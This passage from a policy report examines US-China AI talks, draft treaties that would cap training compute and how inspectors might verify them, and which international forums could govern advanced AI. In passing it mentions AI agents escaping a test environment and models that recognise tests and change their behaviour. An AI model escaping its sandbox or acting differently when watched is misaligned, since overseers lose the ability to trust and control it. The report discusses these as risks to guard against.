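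The governments should also agree on how to interpret an unanswered message. If American officials treated one as proof of an attack, a staffing problem in Beijing could cause a crisis. It would be safer to set a time limit, such as two hours, after which the sender tries a second contact and then the embassy.

A government can also receive a warning and fail to pass it on to the people who need it. In January 1995, Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile attack, and President Yeltsin's aides activated the case he would have used to order a nuclear response. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. A channel for AI warnings therefore needs a route from its official contact to hospitals, power companies and software firms, and governments can only find out whether that route works by running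 a drill.

### Whether the talks are worth holding

Sceptics suspect that such talks mainly serve other purposes, such as delaying a rival's measures. Events in November count against this so far, at least for chip controls. The United States issued its rule on rented computing just before the Shenzhen meeting, and the leaders met even though China's foreign and commerce ministries had objected. Domestic regulation is easier to delay this way, because a president who has announced joint guardrails could tell Congress to wait for them, even if no negotiation has begun.

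Others think the talks are a chance to spy, and some American supporters of dialogue come close to saying so. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, said that talking gives the United States "visibility into where China is going" with AI and helps it understand Chinese vulnerabilities, which she also mentioned exploiting, according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Chinese officials who read her remarks have a reason to send well-briefed diplomats and keep their engineers at home. Some in China are already suspicious of American motives. Asia Times (2026) reports that state media and commentators attributed Washington's interest in talks to a fear of falling behind.

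Some of what each side learns in talks could make both safer. In the 1950s, the United States did not know how few missiles the Soviet Union had, and this contributed to a dangerous build-up. A government that hears how its rival tests models may discover that the rival is more careful than it feared, or less careful. Governments can manage the risk of revealing too much by sending delegates who know about testing and incident response but not about unreleased models or military projects.

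Talks can also be for show, giving leaders a success to announce without either government having to change anything. Bessent himself warned against illusions about the two countries' differences over AI, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows. China Daily's editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) accuses Washington of contradicting itself by urging cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports.

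An adviser can test whether a channel between the governments is serious by asking for things that take some effort: a named office at each end, a written list of incidents that require a warning, and a date for a drill. The governments could base the first drill on the published timeline of the Hugging Face break-in, so that neither would reveal new secrets. If a government refused to rehearse even a public incident, that would be good evidence that the channel exists mainly for show.

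Supporters of dialogue reply that regular contact, even without trust, builds habits that help in a crisis. The Chinese and US militaries already meet every year, so their officers know whom to ask when two ships nearly collide. From 18 to 20 November, while the leaders were meeting in Shenzhen, officers from both countries met in Shanghai, reviewed how they had applied their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and settled the agenda for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026).

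Governments can break such habits, however. China cancelled these maritime talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The talks would have been most useful then, because the risk of an accident near the island had risen. An AI dialogue between the same two governments could end just as abruptly.

Knowledge shared in talks remains useful even if the talks collapse. If Chinese engineers learn from an American account how AI agents got out of a test environment, they can fix the same weakness in their own laboratories. McGuire, despite his doubts, also thinks dialogue could help each government understand the risks of advanced AI. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University suggests beginning with a conversation about how each country sees those risks and what it can do about them at home. Two governments can disagree about the danger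 without knowing why, and hearing each other's reasons is an easy way to find out whether they disagree about the evidence or about what each is willing to risk. Such a conversation would do little to restrain a government that wanted to race regardless.

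## Drafting an agreement to slow or limit development that can be checked

If two governments decide that mutual restraint is in their interest, they have to go beyond regular talks and agree on what neither may do, for how long, how each would discover a breach, and how it could respond.

### What the main proposals would limit

The shortest proposal is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. Roussel and colleagues report that it calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep control of it, and until the public strongly supports building it. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the statement. In the institute's polling, 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

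The statement would not work as a treaty, because nobody can tell in advance whether a particular training run will produce a superintelligence. Two governments could sign it and each insist that its own project fell short of superintelligence. The looser American use of "super intelligence" would add to the confusion.

Fudenberg and Koh report that Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay, which urged companies to "pace the frontier", soon won support from Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a related open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which urges the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that pacing would require. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* explains that these are mostly verification tools, which would let the two countries slow down without naively trusting each other. The letter's request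 is easier to grant than the others because a government can pay for research without giving up any AI development.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, offer a full draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and their draft rests on the fear that superintelligence would kill everyone. It has four main rules on training and chips:

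- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list.
- People may go on using existing models, but may not train them further with more than 10²³ operations.
- Within 120 days, governments must gather every set of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared, monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

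The top limit is a hundredth of New York's threshold for a frontier model. It is also below the 3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025. The treaty would therefore freeze general-purpose AI at roughly its present level.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a less restrictive deal, "Plan A", which the group recommends but does not predict. In its scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two governments ban runaway intelligence explosions but let AI keep improving for some years. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), companies scale up quickly in the early 2030s, then pause in the middle of the decade, when models match human geniuses, to give alignment research time.

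| Proposal | What it limits | Who is bound | What ends the limit | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | Everyone, in principle | Scientific consensus and public support | Nothing specified |
| Amodei's essay | Speed of frontier development | Companies that choose to slow down | Safety research catches up | No agreed penalty |
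| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Nothing yet; it asks for tools | Nobody | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| MIRI draft treaty | Large training runs, some AI research, unmonitored chips | States that join; others lose access to chips | A proven record in alignment, and other safeguards | Sanctions, then sabotage or military strikes |
| Plan A | Runaway intelligence explosions | The United States and China, and the chip industry they influence | Enough progress on alignment, by 2040 in the scenario | Threat to sabotage or destroy data centres |

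The MIRI draft is the most specific about how to handle breaches. A government accused of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. An executive council, at first only the United States and China, can then order more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence of a project aimed at superintelligence may attack it, and the other members promise not to retaliate.

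The council can act only by consensus, so either country could apparently block a finding against itself. Relaxing the limits would also require both countries to agree. A government losing the race would have good reason to withhold its consent, whatever the state of alignment research. A drafter could reduce that temptation by listing in advance the tests that would justify raising a limit.

### How large a hidden training run would be

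Whether inspectors can enforce a compute limit depends on how many chips a violator would need. A chip about as fast as an H100 can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training uses 40% of that capacity, the chip completes about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would then need about 2.9 million chip-days, or 30,000 chips for about 96 days. A run of 10²⁴ operations would need only 300 chips for the same time.

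These two projects would look very different from outside. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, the 30,000 chips need 45 megawatts and the 300 chips need 0.45. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that xAI's Colossus, the most powerful AI cluster in March 2025, needed 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. At that rate, the larger project would use as much power as 37,500 households, and the smaller one as much as 375.

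Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate a data centre with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. A government could therefore check a limit of 10²⁶ operations largely from outside, but a limit of 10²⁴ would require help from the suspected country's authorities. This is why the draft treaty sets its limit on unmonitored chips so low. With 16 chips, a run of 10²⁴ operations would take about five years on the assumptions above. Scher and colleagues put it at two years, because they assume the chips run at 50% of capacity and use less precise numbers, which they process twice as fast.

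### How a limit on training compute weakens

Like New York's threshold, a treaty limit on training compute would become outdated as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability has fallen by two-thirds each year. If that continued, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would require far fewer chips within a few years.

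| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips needed for a 96-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 30,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10,000 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,300 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 370 |

After a little more than four years, a company could match today's 10²⁶ model without breaking a 10²⁴ limit. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research into more efficient training and better AI chips, as well as large training runs. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but without some restriction on it, the parties would have to lower the limit every year and look for ever smaller sites.

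A state could also hide a prohibited training run by distributing it across many sites. Instead of putting 30,000 chips in one building, it could put 300 in each of 100 buildings and link them. If the slower connections reduced training speed by a fifth, the run would take about 120 days instead of 96. Each building would be hard to find, but if inspectors had an independent 5% chance of discovering each one, they would have a 99% chance of discovering at least one. The state would be much more likely to escape detection if all the sites were in military bases that no inspector could enter.

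A limit on training also misses much of what happens afterwards. A model can do better on a hard problem by working on it for longer. If a normal answer takes 10¹⁵ operations and a developer lets the model use a thousand times as many, the answer occupies one chip for about 42 minutes, and none of that counts as training. Distillation from a large existing model would also help a developer stay under the limit. The draft treaty partly addresses this by limiting further training of old models, somewhere between 50 and 100 of which had already passed 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025.

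The larger danger is that existing models could do AI research themselves. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that the models of the time were not obviously able to speed up work on superintelligence much. That judgement is harder to defend now that OpenAI's agents finish nearly half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. If existing models can substantially automate AI research, an agreement has to control how people use them, which Scher and colleagues say would require more invasive measures.

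### Checking in layers

According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its work on verification, a government needs to know where a rival's AI chips are, how the rival uses them, and what its AI systems can do. No single method can establish all of this, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification. Most schemes combine versions of the following five methods.

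#### Chip production and sales

Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print them. Inspectors could therefore count chips as they leave a few factories and follow each one to a declared data centre. The same checks would have to cover China's growing chip industry. The draft treaty requires 14 days' notice before a chip moves and counts a broken chip as working until inspectors have certified its destruction.

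Chips already in use are harder to trace. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that governments could find 98.5% of them through power use and the sales records of companies such as Nvidia. If the world had the equivalent of 20 million H100s, the other 1.5% would be equivalent to 300,000. Someone who gathered those chips unnoticed could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in ten days. The project's team disagreed about hidden projects, and in *Additional research for Plan A* it admits to "substantial uncertainty".

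Missing chips are less dangerous under Plan A than under the draft treaty. Plan A lets lawful AI keep improving, so a hidden project would have to overtake rivals that have about 66 times as many chips. Under the draft treaty, a hidden project could take the lead by making any progress, because lawful development stops.

#### Inspection of data centres

At declared sites, inspectors can count chips, install cameras and measure power use. For suspected secret sites, the draft treaty allows "challenge inspections" at 24 hours' notice, up to 20 a year in each country. But the executive council has to approve each one by consensus, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled this clause, avoids this problem by requiring a three-quarters vote of its council to stop an inspection. For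 two members, the simplest fix would be to let each government use a fixed number of inspections without the other's consent.

#### Checks on what chips have computed

An inspector who looks at a rack of chips can't see whether they are answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. The operator could hand over its records, but these may contain trade secrets, personal data or military plans. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe a way to check the records without reading them:

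1. While the chips work, trusted hardware turns the code and data into a short string called a cryptographic commitment. The string reveals nothing about the data, but it would no longer match if someone altered them.
2. The operator gives these strings to the other government.
3. It later sends the original data, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that both governments have built and guard together.
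4. Computers there confirm that the data match the strings, then test whether the work broke the rules.
5. Only the result leaves the building.

The strings could come from security features that some leading AI chips already have, or from new devices attached to a data centre's network. Either way, the method covers only computers that inspectors know about.

As a cruder check, inspectors could allow only slow cables between chips. Training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does, so the data centre could still serve customers but would be poor at training. Better methods of distributed training would weaken this check too.

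#### Intelligence-gathering

Satellites can detect construction and waste heat, and spies may learn what a building is for. The draft treaty adapts a Cold War rule under which each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide activities from them. It also assumes that the United States and China will each keep spying and reach their own conclusions, because neither would rely on an international body alone. Intelligence is most useful for finding sites that a government has not declared, and is much less likely to reveal every computation inside them.

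#### Protection for whistleblowers

A secret project needs skilled people, who are scarce. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. Their draft agreement would void any contract that stops an employee from reporting a breach and offer asylum to informants and their families.

If a secret project employs 200 people and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. If fear of prison cuts each person's chance to 0.1%, the figure falls to 18%. Protecting whistleblowers therefore makes a great difference, but a government willing to break the treaty may also stop its scientists from travelling.

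The layers are strongest when they fail independently. If each of the five independently had a 50% chance of exposing a hidden project, the project would have a 3% chance of escaping them all. But if the project were inside a closed military base, where inspections, computing checks and whistleblowers all failed, two layers would remain and it would have a 25% chance of escaping detection.

### What governments can check today

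Harack and colleagues find that states can already verify some agreements on AI, such as a joint project to which each contributes money or chips. States could also share knowledge about AI risks, provided the sender can tolerate some misuse. Rules about what data centres compute, which both the MIRI draft and Plan A need, cannot be verified today, but Harack and colleagues expect that they could be after five years of serious effort. They expect verification of rules for AI-enabled weapons to remain limited. The understanding on military AI that Bessent reported from Shenzhen therefore concerns one of the hardest things to check.

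Devices attached to a network might be ready after several months of focused work, though nobody knows what they would cost or how well they would work at scale. New security features inside the chips would take several years to design and spread. Chipmakers such as Nvidia and Huawei might have to take part, and a foreign government would struggle to confirm that the new circuits had no secret purpose, because a full examination destroys the chip. The neutral data centre still has to be designed. Harack and colleagues based these judgements on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including rapid progress in algorithms and distributed training that works almost as well as training in one place.

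Plan A allows only one or two years for the technology it needs. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman points out that the project's own assessment lists core work on inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. He also rejects the claim that such verification needs no trust. Each government would still have to trust the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and the rules of evidence, and to believe that the other was not using inspections to spy.

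An agreement signed before verification technology is ready would have to rely on human inspectors and hardware shutdowns. The draft treaty puts inspectors on site and requires operators to turn off any AI hardware that inspectors can't monitor well enough. These measures would be costly, which adds to the case for funding verification research early. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Harack and colleagues also suggest building AI data centres away from secret military equipment, a cheap precaution that would make later inspections reveal less.

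### Lessons from nuclear, chemical and biological arms control

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Some precursor chemicals | Very little | Advanced chips, for now |
| Civilian use of the same inputs | Power stations | Much of the chemical industry | Medicine and research | Most of what the chips do |
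| Routine international inspections | Yes | Yes | No | Feasible for data centres |
| Ease of copying | Each bomb needs new material | Each batch needs new material | Living agents multiply | Almost free |

Nuclear arms control is the most encouraging comparison, because it also depends on a scarce input. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, with about 1,400 cameras and over 23,000 seals. Chips resemble enriched uranium in that few factories can make them and large quantities are hard to hide. But the computing power needed to reach a given AI capability falls by two-thirds every year, unlike the uranium needed for a bomb. A forbidden model, unlike a bomb, can also be copied onto a drive and run elsewhere, so inspectors who arrive after the training has finished may be too late.

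Chemical arms control is a closer parallel to AI in how it affects private companies. The same factories can make pesticides and ingredients for nerve agents, so the Chemical Weapons Convention requires governments to regulate their chemical industries, and the United States passed a law in 1998 to do so. Members have declared 97 production facilities and verifiably destroyed most of them. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile, but international investigators later concluded that its forces had used sarin in 2017. Inspectors can confirm what a government has declared far more easily than they can prove that it has declared everything.

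The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows the risk of signing an agreement before working out how to check it. The convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which Russia's president acknowledged only in 1992. Biological weapons are also the weapons most similar to software, since a small team with ordinary laboratory equipment can do great harm. If training a dangerous AI ever needs only a few dozen chips, an AI agreement will be similarly hard to check.

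Negotiators have sometimes limited only what they could check. The test ban treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear explosions because they were hard to detect. An AI agreement could start with data centres of more than 10,000 chips and add smaller ones as inspectors gained experience. Scher and colleagues consider a much faster version, in which governments would declare sites with over 100,000 chips within ten days and those with over 10,000 in the following thirty days. They warn that each stage would give anyone cheating more time to hide chips.

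### Objections to an agreement

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objected to the Statement on Superintelligence, arguing that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", Roussel and colleagues report. The objection is sound if the United States stops alone. Scher and colleagues themselves think a unilateral halt would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. The objection is weaker against an agreement that binds both countries, because any advantage would then depend on how much cheating went unnoticed.

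Open withdrawal may be a greater threat than secret cheating. A state that left with 100,000 working chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days, well within the three months' notice that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires for withdrawal. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would lengthen the warning to a decade or more, according to Scher and colleagues, but the world would lose the chips' other uses. As a compromise, inspectors could switch off a country's large clusters on the day it gives notice.

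Established companies might also benefit unfairly. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect the profits of firms already ahead. This is a strong objection to the draft treaty, because companies that trained large models before the limit could keep selling them, while a newcomer could never lawfully train an equal. Developers have published the weights of some large models, so newcomers could at least offer competing services based on those. A government could also tax the profits from older models or make their owners license them to competitors.

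An agreement would also give states the power to track chips, question researchers and decide which ideas scientists may publish. American law has a precedent in the 1946 Atomic Energy Act, which makes some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even outside government. The courts have never settled whether that is constitutional.

Scher and colleagues reply that without an agreement, between one and ten people might control a superintelligence, which would be a far worse concentration of power. This comparison will persuade only someone who expects superintelligence soon. If it is decades away, citizens would live under the surveillance for years in return for little protection. An agreement could limit the damage with narrow powers, court review and an expiry date that both governments must vote to extend.

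The lost benefits would also be large. The draft treaty allows special exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. People could keep using today's models but would not get better general-purpose ones, perhaps for decades. Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but doubt that it would be enough. Much less would be lost under Plan A. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the Plan A scenario still includes extraordinary economic growth, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. But the scenario is imagined, so a government can't count on such growth when it weighs an agreement's drawbacks.

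### Signs that an agreement is failing

Some signs of hidden chips would appear in the records. Suppose a country declares a million chips and normally reports that 2% of them break each year. If it then reports 6%, the extra 40,000 chips, if they still worked, would be enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations in 72 days. A faulty batch could also explain the change, and inspectors could check by asking to see the broken chips.

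Other signs would come from how the parties behave. A government might start missing the deadline for answering complaints, object to every proposed inspector, or move data centres into military bases. Well-known researchers might stop publishing and leave no trace of a new employer. Both governments might also grant their own companies more and more exemptions. Neither would then complain, and the agreement would weaken without a breach.

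An agreement could fail even if everyone obeyed it, because small, approved training runs might begin to produce models that match ones that once took 10²⁶ operations. Inspectors should therefore test the models from these runs to check whether the limit still serves its purpose. The draft treaty lets the head of its technical body change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both the United States and China approve it.

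## Choosing between two-power talks, coalitions and worldwide bodies

The United States and China could agree between themselves to limit AI, but they would need other countries to make the agreement work. Inspectors would have to count chips at factories in Taiwan, and companies elsewhere could keep developing what the two powers had given up. The two governments therefore have to decide where to negotiate and whom to invite. A good forum would include the states able to build the most capable systems, decide quickly, and reach agreements that excluded states accept.

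| Forum | Includes the United States and China? | Decides quickly? | Will excluded states accept the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China talks | Both | Yes, if the two leaders agree | Uncertain |
| AI summits | Both | No, they meet about once a year | Mostly, since many states attend |
| Network of AI safety institutes | United States only | On testing methods, perhaps | China has little reason to |
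| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Both can take part | No | No state is excluded |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China only | Untested | Western governments probably won't |

### Summits and safety institutes

The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, where the United States and China both signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks. The Paris summit in February 2025 focused more on economic opportunity, and the United States and Britain refused to sign its declaration. Vice-President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation, while the British government wanted more on national security and clearer plans for global governance. In New Delhi in February 2026, the United States and China endorsed a voluntary declaration.

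The summits have attracted the most important governments by requiring little of them. Their most useful product is probably the International AI Safety Report (2026), which gives governments a shared account of the evidence on matters such as models that can recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour. More than 100 experts worked on the report, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to its advisory panel.

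The next summit is in Geneva in June 2027. If the length of the tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow sixteenfold between the New Delhi and Geneva summits.

The network of safety institutes also began in Seoul, where ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent, according to the Atlantic Council's *Advancing AI safety requires international collaboration*. Its members compare methods of testing models. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists the members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 they made Britain the coordinator and dropped "safety" from the network's name, as the Trump administration had already done with its own institute's name.

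China is not a member of the network, and its members would hesitate to show a rival how they find dangerous abilities in a model. The network can spread good testing methods, but it can't require companies to use them.

### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly appointed an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI early in 2026, over the objections of the United States, which thought the panel exceeded the UN's mandate. The panel has 40 experts from every region. It published a preliminary report on 1 July, days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and will finish its first full assessment in 2027, according to Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation*.

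Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that the UN's scientific panel recognised that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act. A body that takes a year or more over each assessment can't avoid this problem, though its findings may persuade governments that distrust both American and Chinese experts. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such panels need both scientific independence and political legitimacy, and decline without them.

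A UN body with real powers is still a proposal. In September 2026 the leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a joint initiative by Norway and the President of Finland. They asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. They named no thresholds, and the text is not binding.

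The initiative's two founders prefer different forums. President Alexander Stubb of Finland would like something similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency within the UN, but doesn't want governments to reject the idea just because it involves the UN. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, finds the G7 and G20 more focused, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. The G20 has an advantage over the G7 because it includes China, as well as India, Brazil and South Africa. Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and plans to make AI a priority, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). But the G20 works by consensus, so the United States or China could block a decision.

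### China's new organisation

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. It had 38 members by mid-August, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). Its members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) describes WAICO's leadership and governance as still unsettled, so it is unclear how fast it could act. The most concrete offer at its launch was China's promise of 5,000 training places for developing countries.

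aicentral's *China Plants The Flag* points out that no major Western democracy joined WAICO, which has its headquarters in Shanghai. At the launch, President Xi opposed "overstretching" national security, a criticism of American chip controls. India also stayed out. According to the Financial Express' *What is WAICO?*, it had joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on technology supply chains, in February. ChinaTechNews reported in August that Washington was drafting a letter telling 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps.

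Such a letter could do harm. Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan have all joined WAICO and signed the September call, and Kenya also belongs to the network of safety institutes. These countries could pass testing methods and incident warnings between the two camps, but not if Washington makes them leave one.

### What other states control

Advanced chipmaking depends on ASML's machines from the Netherlands, TSMC's factories in Taiwan, Japanese companies that supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals, and South Korean companies that supply most of the high-bandwidth memory. If any of these four countries stopped exports, chip production would suffer around the world.

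So far they have mostly used this power as Washington wanted. Japan and the Netherlands restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China in 2023 after American pressure. The four would find it much harder to stop supplies to a reckless American company, because they all rely on the United States for their security. An export ban would also leave a developer with all the chips it already had. It would be less risky for the four to start a shared register of where advanced chips go, which any later agreement would need.

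The European Union's AI Act sets conditions for selling AI in its large market. Developers may respond by releasing products late in Europe, or not at all. The law also has little power over a model that an American company uses only in its own laboratory.

Britain's strength is testing. Its AI Security Institute employs specialists who can examine a model before release, and on 12 November 2026 Britain and Norway agreed to share testing practices. But the institute depends on companies to give it access to their models. Chatham House reports that the government is considering a law to make developers report serious incidents, which would provide information that companies might not volunteer.

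### A joint condition for market access

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that middle powers jointly open their markets only to developers that accept independent audits and testing before deployment, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). These countries, such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members, would also share test facilities and a system for monitoring incidents. LaForge and Orr hope to have a common agenda ready for the Geneva summit.

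Coalition members would need to act together. Suppose a developer earns $100 million a year in each of ten countries, and meeting their safety conditions would cost it $400 million a year. If only one country imposed the conditions, the developer would leave that market and lose $100 million a year. If all ten did, leaving would cost it $1 billion a year, so it would comply. It would still comply if five countries dropped out, but not if seven did.

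The coalition would be difficult to hold together. If a developer refused to comply, members would have to do without its models until the developer gave way, while any member that left the coalition could get them immediately. Countries outside the coalition would get safer models without risking their access. The United States might also threaten members with tariffs.

In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), Gideon Rachman doubts the project more broadly because he thinks smaller nations are already dangerously dependent on the great powers, and he expects AI to make this worse. Events in June 2026 supported his view, when the US government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to cut off foreign users. A country can't gain much by threatening to exclude a product that Washington may withdraw anyway.

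Some writers would rather reduce that dependence first. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* proposes that the EU and countries such as Canada, India and Japan share the cost of developing frontier AI. They would start far behind, since the United States and China host around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity. In 2024 those two countries released 73 leading models, while all others released 13. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* cites Airbus as a precedent for pooling resources, but Airbus took about three decades to match Boeing's deliveries. A successful club would also add a competitor to the race, and in most of the cases Armstrong and colleagues consider, an added competitor makes a disaster more likely.

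A market condition could work sooner, and leading companies have already accepted parts of it. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), nine governments and nine companies signed commitments on 9 November. Britain, France and Japan, which had not joined the September call at its launch, signed this time, as did OpenAI and Anthropic. Google, Meta and xAI did not. The developers promised to be able to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. They also promised to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". On incidents, the signatories agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. If the nine governments want to try LaForge and Orr's idea, they could begin by buying AI for public services only from companies that keep these promises.

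### Starting with two powers or with everyone

In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators took less than two weeks to agree on a treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They opened it to other states, and more than 100 signed within months. France and China refused to sign because they saw it as a way to preserve other countries' lead. China exploded its first bomb in 1964 and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980. France continued its atmospheric tests until 1974.

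By contrast, many states negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear tests, together in Geneva. They worked under a consensus rule, which allowed India to block the text in 1996. The treaty's supporters then took it to the UN General Assembly, which approved it by 158 votes to three. But it can't enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and 30 years later it still hasn't, partly because neither the United States nor China has ratified it.

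The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 combined the two approaches. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the draft, but they needed countries without nuclear weapons to give up the right to build them. In return, those countries were promised access to civilian nuclear technology and negotiations on disarmament. Nearly every state has joined, though France and China waited until 1992, and India, Pakistan and Israel never did. The treaty has caused lasting resentment because it gives special status to states that had exploded a nuclear bomb before 1967.

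For AI, these cases favor starting with a deal between the United States and China, the two countries most able to build superintelligence. In 1963, France already had the bomb and China was close, so the test ban left out the states most likely to break it. A US-China AI deal would start from a stronger position, but that may not last. If training efficiency keeps improving at its recent pace, dozens of governments could afford to match today's leading models within about four years.

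The two governments would therefore have only a few years to bring in other countries. They could show a draft early to the countries that make chips and to large developing countries such as India and Brazil, and state in the text how others can join. To avoid the kind of resentment caused by the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, they could set an expiry date for any special rights of the first signatories.

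China would not accept Taiwan as a state party, so negotiators need another way to include its chip factories. They could use a formula similar to the one in the World Trade Organization, where Taiwan is a member as a "separate customs territory".

### What poorer states would gain

Poorer states may suspect that safety rules will preserve other countries' advantage. The Indian Express' *In China’s creation of new global AI body, a push for lead* warns that genuine safety concerns could become "a cloak for technology denial", as has happened with environmental standards and child labour. It cites Anthropic's withdrawal of its models from foreigners as an example.

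This complaint doesn't refute the safety concerns, and an uncontrolled AI would endanger poor countries too, but the unfairness is real. The International AI Safety Report estimates that fewer than 10% of people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, while in some countries over half do. According to WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026), the UN panel found that many developing countries rely on systems they can't build, inspect or adapt. A limit on large training runs would make it harder for them to reduce this reliance.

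The benefits offered so far are small. If China divided its 5,000 training places equally among the 134 developing countries for which Oweke negotiated, each would get about seven a year. The leaders who signed the September call want every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation, but they committed no money to it.

Larger offers could create new problems. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) argues that the UN's plans to spread AI rely on private investment and could leave poorer countries more dependent on the same few companies. A hospital in Kenya would get limited value from free use of an American model if the US government could end that access overnight.

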